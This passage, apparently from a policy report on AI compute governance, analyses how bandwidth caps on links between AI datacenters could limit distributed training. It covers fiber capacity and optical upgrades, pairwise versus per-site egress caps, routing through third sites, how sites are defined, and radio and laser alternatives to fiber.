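The weak rating against states also seems right, at least without inspections. A government can lay fiber between its own sites and not report it. Under the treaty draft, inspectors would have continuous access to declared facilities, and a technical body could restrict the bandwidth between chips or between chips and their datacenter's network. That provision does not mention links between sites, but the equipment that feeds those links is in the same buildings, where inspectors could check it. They would also have to look for cables that bypass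 that equipment.

MIRI's researchers are much more favorable toward limits inside a datacenter. Scher and Thiergart wanted inspections, cameras, and a regulator to check the supply of approved cables. They also suggested metal enclosures to block hidden radio links. They thought better distributed training was unlikely to close the gap between gradient traffic and text traffic.

These views are compatible, because Rahman was writing about hidden groups of chips and Scher and Thiergart about inspected pods. A large declared site is as easy to inspect as a pod, but it lacks the pod's wide gap between lawful traffic and training traffic. A workable link cap therefore depends on whether regulators could exempt ordinary traffic by limiting only the links between AI sites, and whether owners would accept limits low enough to affect low-communication training on those links.

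*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that capping the bandwidth between chips may not slow training much, even inside datacenters, and that evasion may be difficult to detect unless regulators can link the use of computing power across separate clusters. According to the forum post, governments could install simple bandwidth limiters with a year's preparation, but these would barely slow reinforcement learning.

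The post recommends adding at least one stricter check. Inspectors could confirm that declared work accounts for more than 95% of a datacenter's computation, erase the machines' memory every few minutes, or recompute enough of the outputs to leave almost no room for hidden data. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge a similar weakness in their limits, which would do little if generating synthetic data came to take up most of the compute used in training. The problem is worse for links between large sites, because each site can compute gradients and generate samples on its own fast network and needs the link only to share the results.

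Limits on networking equipment are also easy to reverse. Scher and Thiergart count this as an advantage if training becomes safe enough to allow again, and as a weakness if a government decides to leave the agreement. Regulators could use the same flexibility to lower a link cap as training methods improve, provided that the law lets them act quickly. Under the treaty draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the cluster size that triggers monitoring if a delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. The Commerce Department's attempt to change a threshold was slower. It published its 300 Gbit/s line in September 2024 and took comments until October 11, but the order on which the proposal rested was no longer in force by the following January.

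## How optical upgrades raise capacity on the same fiber

Even a well-chosen threshold can lose its effect when a link's owner replaces the equipment at its ends. Viettel, a Vietnamese telecom operator, raised the capacity of its backbone from 4 to 25.2 Tbit/s with newer transponders, according to Converge Digest. How much such an upgrade weakens a link cap depends on which quantity the law limits, and the physics of the fiber constrains how large upgrades can be.

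### What limits a strand of fiber

A coherent transponder sends a rapid series of symbols, each a particular combination of strength and phase in the light wave. A symbol carries 4 bits when there are 16 possible combinations and 8 bits when there are 256, according to *World Record* (2026) from NICT, Japan's communications research institute. The transponder also sends separate data on each of light's two polarizations, the perpendicular directions in which the wave can vibrate, which doubles the total. Using more combinations puts more bits in each symbol, but noise then makes the combinations harder to tell apart.

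In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest rate at which any scheme can carry data through noise without errors. For one strand of fiber and two polarizations, the limit is:

capacity = 2 × B × log₂(1 + SNR)

B is the width in hertz of the spectrum in use. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal's power divided by the power of the noise that arrives with it. Long-haul systems have traditionally used the C-band, a range of infrared light about 4.8 THz (trillion hertz) wide. At an SNR of 100, log₂(101) is about 6.66, so the limit is 2 × 4.8 × 6.66, or about 64 Tbit/s in each direction. *Ultra-Wideband Transmission Systems From an Energy Perspective* (Sohanpal, Jarmolovičius and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same SNR for a transponder wired directly to its receiver. Amplifiers along a real route add noise, and if they lowered the SNR to 25, the limit would fall to about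 45 Tbit/s.

Brighter light raises the capacity limit only slightly, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the SNR. Doubling the signal power would raise it from 64 to about 73 Tbit/s, while doubling the spectrum at the same SNR would raise it to 128 Tbit/s. Strong light also distorts itself in the fiber. Lavery, Maher and colleagues (2015), in *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands*, calculated what a fiber could carry if equipment removed all of that distortion. With 15 THz of spectrum, 1 Pbit/s would still require about 100 kilowatts of light at the receiver. With 50 THz, roughly all the spectrum that ordinary fiber can use, about 10 milliwatts would be enough. They put the practical ceiling for one fiber at about 1 Pbit/s.

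Commercial systems run far below that ceiling. *Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks* (Xenos, 2026), a presentation from the American equipment maker Ciena, describes a real link of hundreds of fiber pairs between AI sites. Each pair carries 64 wavelengths at 800 Gbit/s, or 51.2 Tbit/s in each direction. The wavelengths fill the C-band and the neighboring L-band, which together span 9.6 THz. Shannon's limit for that much spectrum is about 128 Tbit/s at an SNR of 100.

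One such pair has 32 times the minimum capacity that synchronous training needs in the two-site example, and could even carry the traffic of the mixture-of-experts version.

### From 100 Gbit/s to 1.6 Tbit/s per wavelength

Until about 2010, long-haul networks could carry only about 10 Gbit/s on each wavelength, according to CableLabs, the cable industry's research organization. Coherent transponders raised this to 100 Gbit/s, and later generations have raised it another 16-fold. Most of the gain came from sending symbols faster, from about 32 billion per second in 2009 to 200 billion in 2024, according to Gazettabyte's *The long game*. Faster symbols take up more spectrum, however, so fewer wavelengths fit on a strand:

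| Rate per wavelength | When it arrived | Wavelengths that fill the C-band | C-band capacity in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | About 2010 | 96 | 9.6 Tbit/s |
| 400 Gbit/s | Industry standard for small modules in 2020 | 64 | 25.6 Tbit/s |
| 800 Gbit/s, small modules | Volume deployment in 2026 | 32 | 25.6 Tbit/s |
| 1.6 Tbit/s | 2024 | 24 | 38.4 Tbit/s |

The rate per wavelength rose 16-fold, but the capacity of the band only quadrupled. Small 800 Gbit/s modules, which plug into an ordinary router, use twice the spectrum of 400 Gbit/s ones, so they don't increase the band's capacity. The system in Xenos's example carries 51.2 Tbit/s, double the 25.6 Tbit/s of a common 400 Gbit/s system, only because it also uses the L-band.

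The 1.6 Tbit/s generation reaches 60% of Shannon's limit for the C-band at an SNR of 100, so better transponders could add at most two-thirds more capacity at that signal quality. As 400 Gbit/s systems spread, Nokia Bell Labs' *400G and the Economic Shannon Limit* argued that the easy gains in capacity were largely over and that new generations would mainly carry a given rate farther. The first 400 Gbit/s wavelengths reached about 200 km or less, and two generations later they reached thousands of kilometers.

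The reach of 800 Gbit/s transmission has also increased. Ciena's first transponder to achieve that rate, announced in 2019, could sustain it over about 200 km, according to Gazettabyte's *Ciena sends a 1.6T optical lambda over a 470km link*. A competing model later carried 800 Gbit/s more than 1,000 km in a commercial network, according to Nokia Bell Labs. In 2025, Ciena sent 800 Gbit/s from one of its small modules over a 1,050 km loop between Chicago and St. Louis without errors (Wilson, 2025, *The quest for high capacity, long reach, industrial strength networks*).

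In 2024, the carrier Arelion ran the first 1.6 Tbit/s trial on a live network, sending one wavelength 470 km between a datacenter and a submarine cable landing station in Virginia. The same equipment has to transmit more slowly on longer routes. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Lumen and Ciena Transmit 1.2 Tbps Wavelength Service Across 3,050 Kilometers* (2025) reported 1.2 Tbit/s on one wavelength in Lumen's live network.

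Owners of AI sites can buy all of this equipment commercially. Gareau's *Optics In and Around the Data Center* (2026) reports that manufacturers ship hundreds of thousands of 400 Gbit/s modules a year. By late 2025, Ciena had 60 customers for its 1.6 Tbit/s transponder, including Arelion, Lumen and Telstra, according to *Ciena to acquire Nubis Communications for high performance optical and electrical interconnects* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog). Vodafone Idea has since deployed it in India, Converge Digest reports.

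In March 2026 Ciena announced chips that would fit 1.6 Tbit/s into a small pluggable module, and a full-spectrum transponder that lights a whole fiber at once. Operators today install 64 modules of 800 Gbit/s at each end of a fiber pair and bring them into service one wavelength at a time. Xenos describes a full-spectrum device that would replace those 64 modules with a single 51.2 Tbit/s unit. If operators adopt such devices, they will buy and activate capacity by the fiber, and a regulator's count of wavelengths will no longer match the units they order.

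### More spectrum, more strands and new kinds of fiber

Transponders are close to Shannon's limit, so the larger gains have to come from elsewhere, such as using more of the spectrum that existing fiber can carry. Commercial systems use up to about 10 THz, according to NICT. In an experiment presented in March 2026, NICT and its partners used 42.4 THz to send an estimated 450 Tbit/s through 39 km of fiber already installed under London, nearly nine times the 51.2 Tbit/s of Xenos's pair. The estimate assumes ideal error correction, and the team processed the received signals afterward rather than in real time.

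A longer route would gain less. Sohanpal and colleagues measured the amplifiers such a system would need, then modeled a 1,040 km route of low-loss fiber. In the model, adding three more bands to the C- and L-bands gave 2.98 times the capacity but used 48% more energy per bit. C-band amplifiers turned about 5% of their electricity into light, compared with 0.4% to 1.3% for the new bands' amplifiers.

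The operator would also need to install new equipment in every amplifier hut along the route. A regulator is more likely to notice that work than a transponder swap inside a datacenter.

A simpler option is to light more fiber pairs. An operator with spare dark fiber needs only the equipment, but amplifiers for many pairs used to take up a lot of room. Ciena's new design fits amplifiers for 128 pairs into one rack, up to 32 times the density of existing equipment. At 51.2 Tbit/s per pair, that rack could serve a route of about 6.6 Pbit/s, more than each link in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. According to Xenos, a 20 Pbit/s AI network would need 22 huts with conventional amplifiers and one with the new ones. Operators could then expand a route inside an existing hut instead of building more huts.

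Manufacturers can also put several light-carrying cores in one strand. According to NICT's *Photonic Network Laboratory*, researchers in 2025 sent 1.02 Pbit/s over 1,808 km through a 19-core fiber with the same outer diameter as ordinary fiber. Each core carried about 54 Tbit/s, close to what a good ordinary strand carries today. A law that limited the number of strands but not cores would therefore allow a 19-fold increase in capacity.

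Hollow-core fiber guides light through a channel of gas instead of solid glass. It cuts delay by 30% and loses less light per kilometer than ordinary fiber, according to Tornatore's *When Less is More* (2026). The shorter delay matters little for synchronous training, since it would save about 7 milliseconds of each 4.8-second step on Epoch AI's 4,800 km ring.

Ordinary glass fiber scatters some light back toward its source, which makes it hard to send data both ways on the same wavelengths in one strand. Hollow-core fiber scatters back less than a hundredth as much. In *423.7 + 426.5 Tb/s GMI Bi-Directional HCF Transmission*, Yang, Aparecido and colleagues (2026) used this to send about 425 Tbit/s in each direction at once through a single 60 km strand. Using each strand in both directions could double a cable's capacity without adding strands. Chinese researchers have also sent 64 Tbit/s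 in a two-way test over 626 miles (about 1,000 km), a more realistic long-haul distance, according to TechRadar's *Chinese researchers send world-record bidirectional data transmission over 626 miles*.

Multi-core and hollow-core fiber both require new cable, so neither threatens a cap on existing routes the way a transponder swap does. Hollow-core fiber is closer to commercial use. The Hong Kong carrier HKT uses it for a 3.2 Tbit/s datacenter link, but the research firm CRU expects adoption at scale to take years because of costs and limited production (Kendall, 2026, *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber*). A law written today could cover both types by counting each core, in each direction, as a separate strand.

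### One upgrade under three kinds of cap

In Xenos's example of a transponder upgrade, an operator replaces 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s, each occupying 150 GHz of spectrum, with 48 wavelengths of 1.6 Tbit/s, each occupying 200 GHz. Both arrangements fill the same 9.6 THz on the same fiber pair, but the upgrade raises capacity by half, from 51.2 to 76.8 Tbit/s.

Suppose a law had frozen the link at its original level, in one of three units:

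| Cap | Lawful capacity before | Lawful capacity after | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fiber pair | 51.2 Tbit/s | 76.8 Tbit/s | Uses the same pair with faster equipment |
| 64 wavelengths | 51.2 Tbit/s | 102.4 Tbit/s | Puts 48 wavelengths on the first pair and 16 on a second |
| 51.2 Tbit/s | 51.2 Tbit/s | 51.2 Tbit/s | Must leave a third of the new equipment's capacity unused |

The fiber-count cap does not restrict the upgrade, because the owner adds no fiber. The cap has the same weakness for larger builds. Epoch AI's design needs about 120 fiber pairs for each 6 Pbit/s link at 800 Gbit/s per wavelength, but 79 would be enough with the upgraded equipment. A cap of 100 pairs, for example, would block that training run only until the owner installed new transponders.

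A cap on the number of wavelengths loosens in proportion to the data rate of each wavelength, even when the fiber's total capacity grows more slowly. In 2010, the strictest such cap, a single wavelength, would have held the two sites to 100 Gbit/s, far too little for them to gain from synchronous pooling. With a 1.6 Tbit/s wavelength, they would train twice as fast as one site under the same law, so the cap would no longer constrain them.

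Caps on bit rate, contracted capacity or measured traffic permit the same rate after an optical upgrade as before it. The weakness of a bit-rate cap is that the equipment may be able to send more than the cap allows. Fujitsu says the latest transceivers can be set anywhere from 100 Gbit/s to 1.2 Tbit/s, depending on the distance. If these transceivers connected two AI sites under a 100 Gbit/s cap, the owner could raise the rate 12-fold on a short route by changing the settings, then change them back after a single training run.

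Transponder upgrades make no difference to low-communication training. In the two-site example, that training needs 4 Gbit/s, which would have fit on a single 10 Gbit/s wavelength of the kind used before 2010.

### Keeping a cap in step with the equipment

**Counting what the equipment can do.** If lit capacity includes everything the installed equipment can carry, an owner gains nothing by reprogramming a transponder.

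One objection to counting transponders at their maximum rate is that owners would use up their allowance on capacity they can't use. A 1.6 Tbit/s transponder that manages only 800 Gbit/s on a long route would count as twice what it delivers. The problem is severe at the cautious threshold of 80 Gbit/s, which even the slowest setting in Fujitsu's range would exceed. Owners would have to use eight older 10 Gbit/s wavelengths, or put a certified device in front of the transponder to limit the data reaching it. That would be a heavy demand on the telecom industry as a whole, but it is reasonable for the few companies that own large AI sites, provided that the law covers only the links between those sites.

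The law could require owners to tell the regulator before installing faster equipment, perhaps 30 days ahead. Inspectors could then check the equipment before anyone used it for training, instead of learning about it from an annual report.

Operators would object that failed modules need replacing within hours. Exempting replacements of the same type would solve that, but inspectors would have to be able to identify every module's type, and operators keep boxes of spares. The notification duty would also have to cover changes of settings. Wilson notes that Ciena's standard software fixes the symbol rate when an operator first sets up a link, and that changing it later interrupts service. However, in a demonstration on production hardware, Ciena gradually lowered the rate from 200 to 110 billion symbols per second while the link carried 800 Gbit/s, with no errors, so a regulator can't rely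 on an interruption in service to reveal a change. Notification should become easier to enforce if operators move to full-spectrum transponders, because each upgrade would then involve a few large devices instead of dozens of small ones.

The regulator could review the limit every two years and tighten a cap on fiber pairs or wavelengths as equipment improved. New generations of equipment are rarely a surprise. When Ciena announced its 1.6 Tbit/s transponder in February 2023, it said that a large datacenter operator had challenged suppliers at a 2021 industry conference to double the bandwidth per channel by 2024 or 2025. The transponder went on general sale in September 2024, so a regulator would have had more than a year and a half from the announcement to prepare.

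A review can also raise a cap, and owners will press for that. Mauldin forecasts that international bandwidth use will grow by 24% a year until 2035. If the regulator raised an 80 Gbit/s cap at the same pace, it would reach 800 Gbit/s in about 11 years, and two sites could then train synchronously as fast as one with ordinary batches. With batches ten times as large, two sites would become faster than one after the first increase. If reviews stall, a bit-rate cap remains just as strict for synchronous training, while a wavelength cap loosens with each new generation of optical equipment.

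The regulator could publish a table that assigns a capacity to every type of transponder, much as policy writers convert accelerators into H100-equivalents. Owners would add up the listed capacities of their equipment, and inspectors could check the total by reading labels, without access to any software.

A transponder is hard to rate at a single capacity because the same module can run at different speeds. Gazettabyte reports that an Acacia module runs at up to 1.2 Tbit/s in one equipment maker's newer chassis but only 800 Gbit/s in the same maker's standard telecom chassis, which can't remove enough heat for the higher speed. Cisco (2025), which owns Acacia, says the same module doubles a fiber's capacity at 1 Tbit/s and raises it by 140% at 1.2 Tbit/s.

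A transponder's capabilities can also change after it goes on sale. The top speed of Ciena's 800 Gbit/s transponder rose from 95 billion symbols per second at launch to nearly 107 billion a few years later. Performance over long distances is also hard to predict. In September 2024 Ciena expected its newest transponder to carry 800 Gbit/s over 3,000 km, but about six months later it carried 1.2 Tbit/s over 3,050 km for Lumen. The regulator would have to list each device at the highest rate anyone had achieved with it and update the list often. This would again overcount capacity on long routes, though listing separate rates for different distances could reduce the error.

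Limiting the spectrum on each strand would avoid the need to rate transponders, because Shannon's formula sets a maximum capacity for a given bandwidth and SNR. A passive optical filter that let through only 50 GHz, the channel width in many older systems, would limit each strand to about 670 Gbit/s at an SNR of 100, whatever transponder the owner installed. That is below the 800 Gbit/s at which synchronous pooling breaks even with ordinary batches. A limit of 80 Gbit/s would require a filter only 6 GHz wide. Inspectors would have to seal the filter, make sure that no other strand bypassed it, and allow for cleaner signals on short routes. At an SNR of 1,000, the same 50 GHz could carry about 1 Tbit/s, which is enough for two sites to train faster than one.

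## Indirect routes and the choice between pairwise and per-site caps

A sealed filter or a certified transponder can hold one link to a set data rate, but two sites can also exchange data through other sites, and a run with many sites can spread its traffic over many links. How well a cap works therefore depends on whether it limits traffic between each pair of sites (a pairwise cap), all traffic leaving a site (a per-site egress cap), or all traffic between groups of sites (a group cap).

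### Routes through a third site

Suppose a pairwise cap allows a data rate of b between any two sites. Sites A and B each have a link to a third site, C. A can send data to B at rate b directly, and at the same rate again through C, which forwards whatever it receives. If k intermediate sites each have links to both A and B, then:

highest rate from A to B = (k + 1) × b

A cap of 80 Gbit/s is just low enough to stop two sites from gaining by synchronous training with batches ten times the ordinary size. Adding a route through one intermediate site cuts their exchange from 200 seconds to 100, the time they need to compute a step, so they train twice as fast as one site. With ordinary batches, they would need more than nine intermediate sites to gain anything.

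A detour adds little delay, only about 5 milliseconds for 1,000 km of extra fiber. Large networks also routinely split traffic over several routes. Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues (2026), in *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability*, describe the backbone that joins Meta's datacenters as eight parallel networks, each of which reaches every region. Traffic from one site to another on this backbone typically travels over a bundle of 16 paths.

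### The smallest cut

In the 1950s the mathematicians L. R. Ford and D. R. Fulkerson worked out the highest rate at which a network can carry data from one site, A, to another, B, over all its routes. A cut is any division of the sites into two groups, with A in one and B in the other. All the data must cross from A's group to B's, so the rate cannot exceed the total capacity of the links that cross in that direction. By their max-flow min-cut theorem, the highest possible rate equals the smallest such total among all cuts.

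With a pairwise cap of b and k intermediate sites, the line drawn tightly around A crosses k + 1 links, and every other line separating A from B crosses at least as many. The smallest cut is therefore (k + 1) × b, and it grows whenever someone connects another site to both A and B. A per-site egress cap instead limits the total traffic crossing the line around A. If that cap is 80 Gbit/s, B cannot receive more than 80 Gbit/s from A by any combination of routes, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the routes are.

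Training is harder than sending data from A to B because every site needs the sum of all the gradients. *On the Computation Rate of All-Reduce* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) proves that sites still cannot combine their data faster than the total bandwidth across any cut, since the sites on one side need information that only the other side has. Under an 80 Gbit/s egress cap, combining 16 Tbit gradients therefore takes at least 200 seconds, however many sites take part. One site alone could finish the whole training step in that time, so synchronous pooling would gain nothing.

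The proof treats each site's data as random, so it cannot be compressed. Developers can compress real gradients, and the limit then applies to the compressed size. They can also exchange updates less often. The low-communication run that needs 4 Gbit/s between two sites would need 7.2 Gbit/s out of each site with ten sites, still far below 80 Gbit/s. An egress cap thus solves the problem of indirect routes but still allows low-communication training.

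### More sites and less traffic per link

Pairwise caps weaken as sites join a run, even if no site forwards data for another. Suppose n sites each have a direct link to all the others, and each site adds up a different 1/n of the gradient. Every site first sends each of the others the part that the recipient has to add up, then sends all of them the finished sum of its own part. Each link therefore carries 2/n of the gradient in each direction per step, and each site sends a total of 2(n − 1)/n, the same as in a ring. With ten sites, each link carries a fifth of what it would with two, while each site sends 1.8 times as much.

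The table shows how this affects the trillion-parameter example with large batches. Every site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the exchange overlaps with computation. Speeds are relative to one site training alone.

| Sites | Load on each link | Load on each site | Speed with 80 Gbit/s per pair | Speed with 80 Gbit/s per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 gradient | 1 gradient | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
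| 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 10 | 0.53 |

A pairwise cap just tight enough to keep two sites from training faster than one would let 20 sites train ten times as fast as one. The per-site egress cap becomes slightly stricter as sites join.

The example exaggerates the effect by keeping the model at one trillion parameters. A developer with ten capped sites would probably train a larger model, and under the three-quarter rule, five times the computing power needs 3.3 times the bandwidth. Each link would then have to carry about 1.1 Tbit/s, a third less than the 1.6 Tbit/s of the two-site case, and each site would have to send 9.6 Tbit/s, six times as much as in that case. If the model grows this way, adding sites still makes a pairwise cap less restrictive, but only slowly, while it quickly makes an egress cap more restrictive.

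The effect of a pairwise cap also depends on the network's layout. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, 23 sites form a ring, and each site has a 6 Pbit/s link to each of its two neighbors, or 12 Pbit/s in total. If the developer instead linked every pair of sites directly, each of the 253 links would need only about 0.55 Pbit/s for the same exchange, though each site would still send 12 Pbit/s in total. A pairwise cap could therefore block the ring but permit the direct links for the same training run.

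No one knows whether developers could spread the load even more thinly. Zhou and Sun show that n sites with equal links between all pairs can combine data at least n/2 times as fast as one link would allow, and at most n − 1 times. For ten sites, that is between five and nine times. Even for three sites, they could not determine the exact limit, which is between 1.5 and 2 times.

The same uncertainty affects the load on each site. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) gives a lower bound of 2(n − 1)/n of the data on what the busiest participant must send. Zhou and Sun note that earlier proofs of this kind cover only methods that keep separate pieces of data separate, and they leave the general case open. A regulator who wants an egress cap to hold against better methods should assume that each site sends one whole gradient per step rather than 1.8 gradients.

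### Caps on groups of sites

A group cap limits the total bandwidth between two sets of sites, such as a company's eastern and western campuses. Engineers already use a similar measure inside datacenters called bisection bandwidth, which is the smallest total capacity between any two equal halves of a cluster. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) calls it the main determinant of how far distributed training can scale. *ForestColl* (2024), which describes a way to plan data exchanges between GPUs, notes that the tightest limit is often on a group of machines. In its example, the bottleneck is the connection out of a whole box of GPUs, rather than the connection of any one GPU.

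O'Gara and colleagues mention capping the total bandwidth among chips as an alternative to limiting how many chips may connect. Capping the total bandwidth among a group of sites would apply a similar idea over longer distances.

A group cap has to be as strict as a cap on two sites, no matter how many sites each group contains, because the sites in a group can add up their gradients among themselves and send one combined gradient across the boundary. If ten sites in the east and ten in the west share an 80 Gbit/s limit, each has an average of 8 Gbit/s for traffic to the other side. The cap also does not stop the ten eastern sites from training together, so the law would need to limit the computing power within each group.

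Someone also has to choose the groups, and there are about 4 million ways to divide 23 sites into two. Meta's *Network hose* (2021) describes a shortcut that Meta uses for a similar problem when it plans its backbone. Its planners consider mainly the divisions that a straight line on a map would produce, because a network with enough capacity for those usually has enough for the more complicated ones. A regulator could not rely on this shortcut, because it would be setting a maximum and a developer could choose a grouping the law had missed.

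### Ordinary traffic

A pairwise cap restricts ordinary traffic least. Under an 80 Gbit/s pairwise cap, a site that exchanges data with ten others can send them 800 Gbit/s in total. Under an egress cap of the same size, it can send each of them 8 Gbit/s on average, minus whatever it sends to customers. Text for customers takes only about 0.5 Gbit/s for 100,000 accelerators, by the earlier estimate, but backups, stored data and split inference take far more. The hospital company's nightly backup alone would fill the egress cap for 72 minutes.

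Large operators are already short of long-distance capacity. Iqbal and colleagues report that bulk transfers, storage and other AI traffic between Meta's regions have grown faster than the company can build capacity. Between June 2021 and July 2022, the number of situations where the next major failure could have disrupted high-priority traffic rose tenfold. A low egress cap would leave operators less room to handle failures. If the cap counts lit capacity, an owner who wants two independent routes, each able to carry all the traffic if the other fails, can use only half of the allowance in normal operation.

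The burden would also vary among AI services. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) argues that ordinary network capacity is enough for short prompts, and that only long prompts, AI agents and busy services that repeatedly reuse the same stored results need extra long-distance bandwidth. Below a certain point, recomputing those results is cheaper than fetching them. An egress cap would push more services toward recomputing, which would use up accelerators that the per-site compute cap already limits.

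A regulator could exempt customer traffic by counting only data sent to other AI sites. That would bring back the problem of indirect routes, since data could reach another AI site through a place that doesn't count as one. A higher allowance for all outgoing traffic would be safer, although every increase also leaves more bandwidth for training across sites.

### Carriers and exchange points

Telecom carriers and internet exchange points, the facilities where networks pass traffic to one another, handle data for thousands of customers. Under a pairwise cap, a regulator would have to ask them how much data travels between two particular AI sites. But a carrier can often see only the data's next destination, so a third site can hide the final one by forwarding the data.

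With an egress cap, the regulator counts capacity at the AI site's connection, so the carrier only has to confirm how much it sold there. Exchange points would need an exemption, because their ordinary traffic would put them far over the limit. Exempting them does not weaken the cap, since all data from an AI site passes through the site's capped connection before it reaches them.

Carriers adopted this way of counting long ago for commercial reasons. Duffield, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Flexible Model for Resource Management in Virtual Private Networks* (1999) that customers could no longer easily predict the traffic between each pair of their offices. *Algorithms for Provisioning Virtual Private Networks in the Hose Model* (2001) contrasts the older "pipe" model, in which a customer orders capacity by stating a rate for every pair of locations, with the "hose" model, in which the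 customer states one rate in and one rate out for each location.

Meta made the same change when planning its own network. For 23 datacenters, the change would reduce the forecast for each service from 506 figures, one for each direction between each pair, to 46.

Group caps suit private networks better than shared ones. Iqbal and colleagues say that Meta plans around the maximum flow from one site to all the others, or from one continent to another, after the worst failure. Meta uses this figure to guarantee a minimum, but it could report a maximum from the same network records. On a shared route between two regions, each carrier would have to work out how much capacity to attribute to each AI company.

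### Sites without accelerators

Combining updates takes little computing power, and Epoch AI notes that some network equipment can even add up gradients as they pass through. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the groups of accelerators normally exchange data only with a central synchronizer, which has no accelerators. A pairwise cap that covered only pairs of AI sites would not restrict such a run, because every transfer would go to or from a site without accelerators.

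Extending the pairwise cap to every computing site would close this gap, but the law would then cover banks, universities, hospitals and any other organization with servers. An egress cap doesn't need that extension. Scher and Thiergart assumed an unmonitored central server when they calculated their pod limits, and each pod still had to send one gradient and receive one per step. Ten sites that use such a server send 1 gradient each instead of 1.8, so the exchange in the example takes 200 seconds instead of 360. The regulator loses some of the margin in the table, but the cap still works because the ten sites together are only as fast as one site alone.

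If the central server belongs to neither group, traffic between two groups could pass through it without counting toward a group cap. The law would have to count everything that leaves a group, whatever its destination.

A central server does weaken an egress cap on reinforcement learning. The training site in the earlier example would need about 120 Gbit/s to supply its nine generating sites directly, but only 13 Gbit/s to send a single copy to a server that duplicated it for them. At 80 Gbit/s, that copy would leave the site in 100 seconds, so the cap would hardly slow the run.

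### What counts as one site

All of these calculations assume that the regulator knows where one site ends and the next begins. If the law gives each site a fixed allowance and leaves short local links uncapped, the owner of a campus gains by registering each building as a separate site. The buildings can still work together over their local network, and each brings its own allowance. The table shows the total that two campuses could exchange under an 80 Gbit/s cap if the owner divided each of them in this way:

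| Sites registered per campus | Pairwise cap | Per-site egress cap | Group cap around each campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 Gbit/s | 80 Gbit/s | 80 Gbit/s |
| 2 | 320 Gbit/s | 160 Gbit/s | 80 Gbit/s |
| 4 | 1.28 Tbit/s | 320 Gbit/s | 80 Gbit/s |

Under a pairwise cap, the total bandwidth allowed between two campuses grows with the square of the number of sites per campus, because every site on one campus forms a pair with every site on the other. If allowances were proportional to computing power, splitting a campus into more sites would gain nothing under an egress cap, since the sites' allowances would add up to that of the whole campus. Under a pairwise cap, splitting each campus into four sites would still give four times the original total.

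The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues offers a model for a definition that is harder to exploit. It counts chips as one cluster if they have a shared location, a shared task or a fast connection. Three eight-GPU servers in one building are a single cluster even if nothing connects them. The bandwidth test adds up all the links between machines, so replacing one fast link with several slow ones makes no difference.

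Under a similar definition, two places joined by more than the permitted bandwidth would count as one site, so the rules would not need a separate ban on links above that limit. Two sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents joined by such a link would count as one site of 200,000, which the compute cap already forbids.

However, such links form chains. If A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three count as one site, even if A and C exchange nothing. A company with a backbone like Meta's would have all its datacenters counted as one site, far above any plausible compute cap. It would have to slow most of its network or give up most of its accelerators.

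A less drastic rule would let an owner draw a boundary around several locations and link them at any speed if their combined computing power stayed under the compute cap. All traffic crossing the boundary would count toward a single egress allowance. Four locations with 25,000 H100-equivalents each could then work as one site without defeating the purpose of either cap. The allowance would have to belong to the boundary rather than to the companies inside it, or an owner could get more allowances by bringing in subsidiaries as tenants.

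Inspectors would have to find every connection that crosses the boundary, including the fiber between locations inside the boundary if someone else could tap into it. A recording device like the one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* could measure egress, but it would miss any data that left by a route the inspectors had not found.

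## Links that do not use fiber

Two AI sites can also exchange data by radio, laser beams through open air, satellite, or storage drives carried from one site to the other. If a law capped only fiber, developers could move training traffic to these channels. In the two-site example, the channels would have to carry at least 1.6 Tbit/s for synchronous training, but only about 4 Gbit/s for low-communication training.

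### Radio links between towers

Mobile phone companies use radio beams to connect towers where laying fiber would cost too much. The fastest of these links use millimeter waves around 70 and 80 GHz, where channels can be very wide. In *Exploring ways to double mmWave capacity*, the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson (2025) simulated 1,619 links in three cities and calculated that wider channels would double the capacity of 96% of them, to 20 Gbit/s, without new hardware. That assumes governments keep spectrum fees manageable.

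One such link could carry several low-communication runs, but only over a short distance. Air and rain weaken millimeter waves, and the technology research firm ABI Research puts their usual range at about 3.5 km, or 7 km if the operator combines them with a lower frequency. Lower frequencies alone travel farther. Ericsson and O2 Telefónica demonstrated 10 Gbit/s over more than 10 km in traditional microwave bands, according to TelecomDrive's *O2 Telefónica picks Ericsson to test 5G wireless backhaul for non-urban areas*. At 10 km per hop, connecting two sites 100 km apart would take nine relay towers, which is a modest project for a company that builds datacenters.

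Synchronous training would need 1.6 Tbit/s, or 80 parallel links of 20 Gbit/s, and spectrum would run short. TelecomLead's *Ericsson and Deutsche Telekom achieve 100 Gbps in a trial microwave link* describes a 2019 test over 1.5 km in Athens. The equipment sent eight data streams at once and, by Ericsson's account, peaked at about 55 bits per second per hertz of spectrum. Even at that rate, 1.6 Tbit/s would take about 29 GHz in each direction, and the whole 70/80 GHz band has only 10 GHz for both directions combined. An owner could reuse the same frequencies on paths far enough apart, but that would mean building several chains of towers.

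A regulator could find these links fairly easily. ABI Research's *Microwave Backhaul Ascending Toward the W-Band* describes millimeter-wave links as licensed or lightly licensed, so telecom authorities should have records of many of them. The dishes also have to face each other across open ground, usually from towers or roofs.

### Lasers through the air

Ground lasers send data through the air as light. One supplier, Taara, began at Alphabet's research lab X. Its Lightbridge system sends up to 20 Gbit/s over up to 20 km, according to X. The newer Taara Beam carries up to 25 Gbit/s over up to 10 km, and workers can mount it on a roof or pole in hours. TelcoNews reports that Taara expects people to use the Beam in datacenter clusters, among other places.

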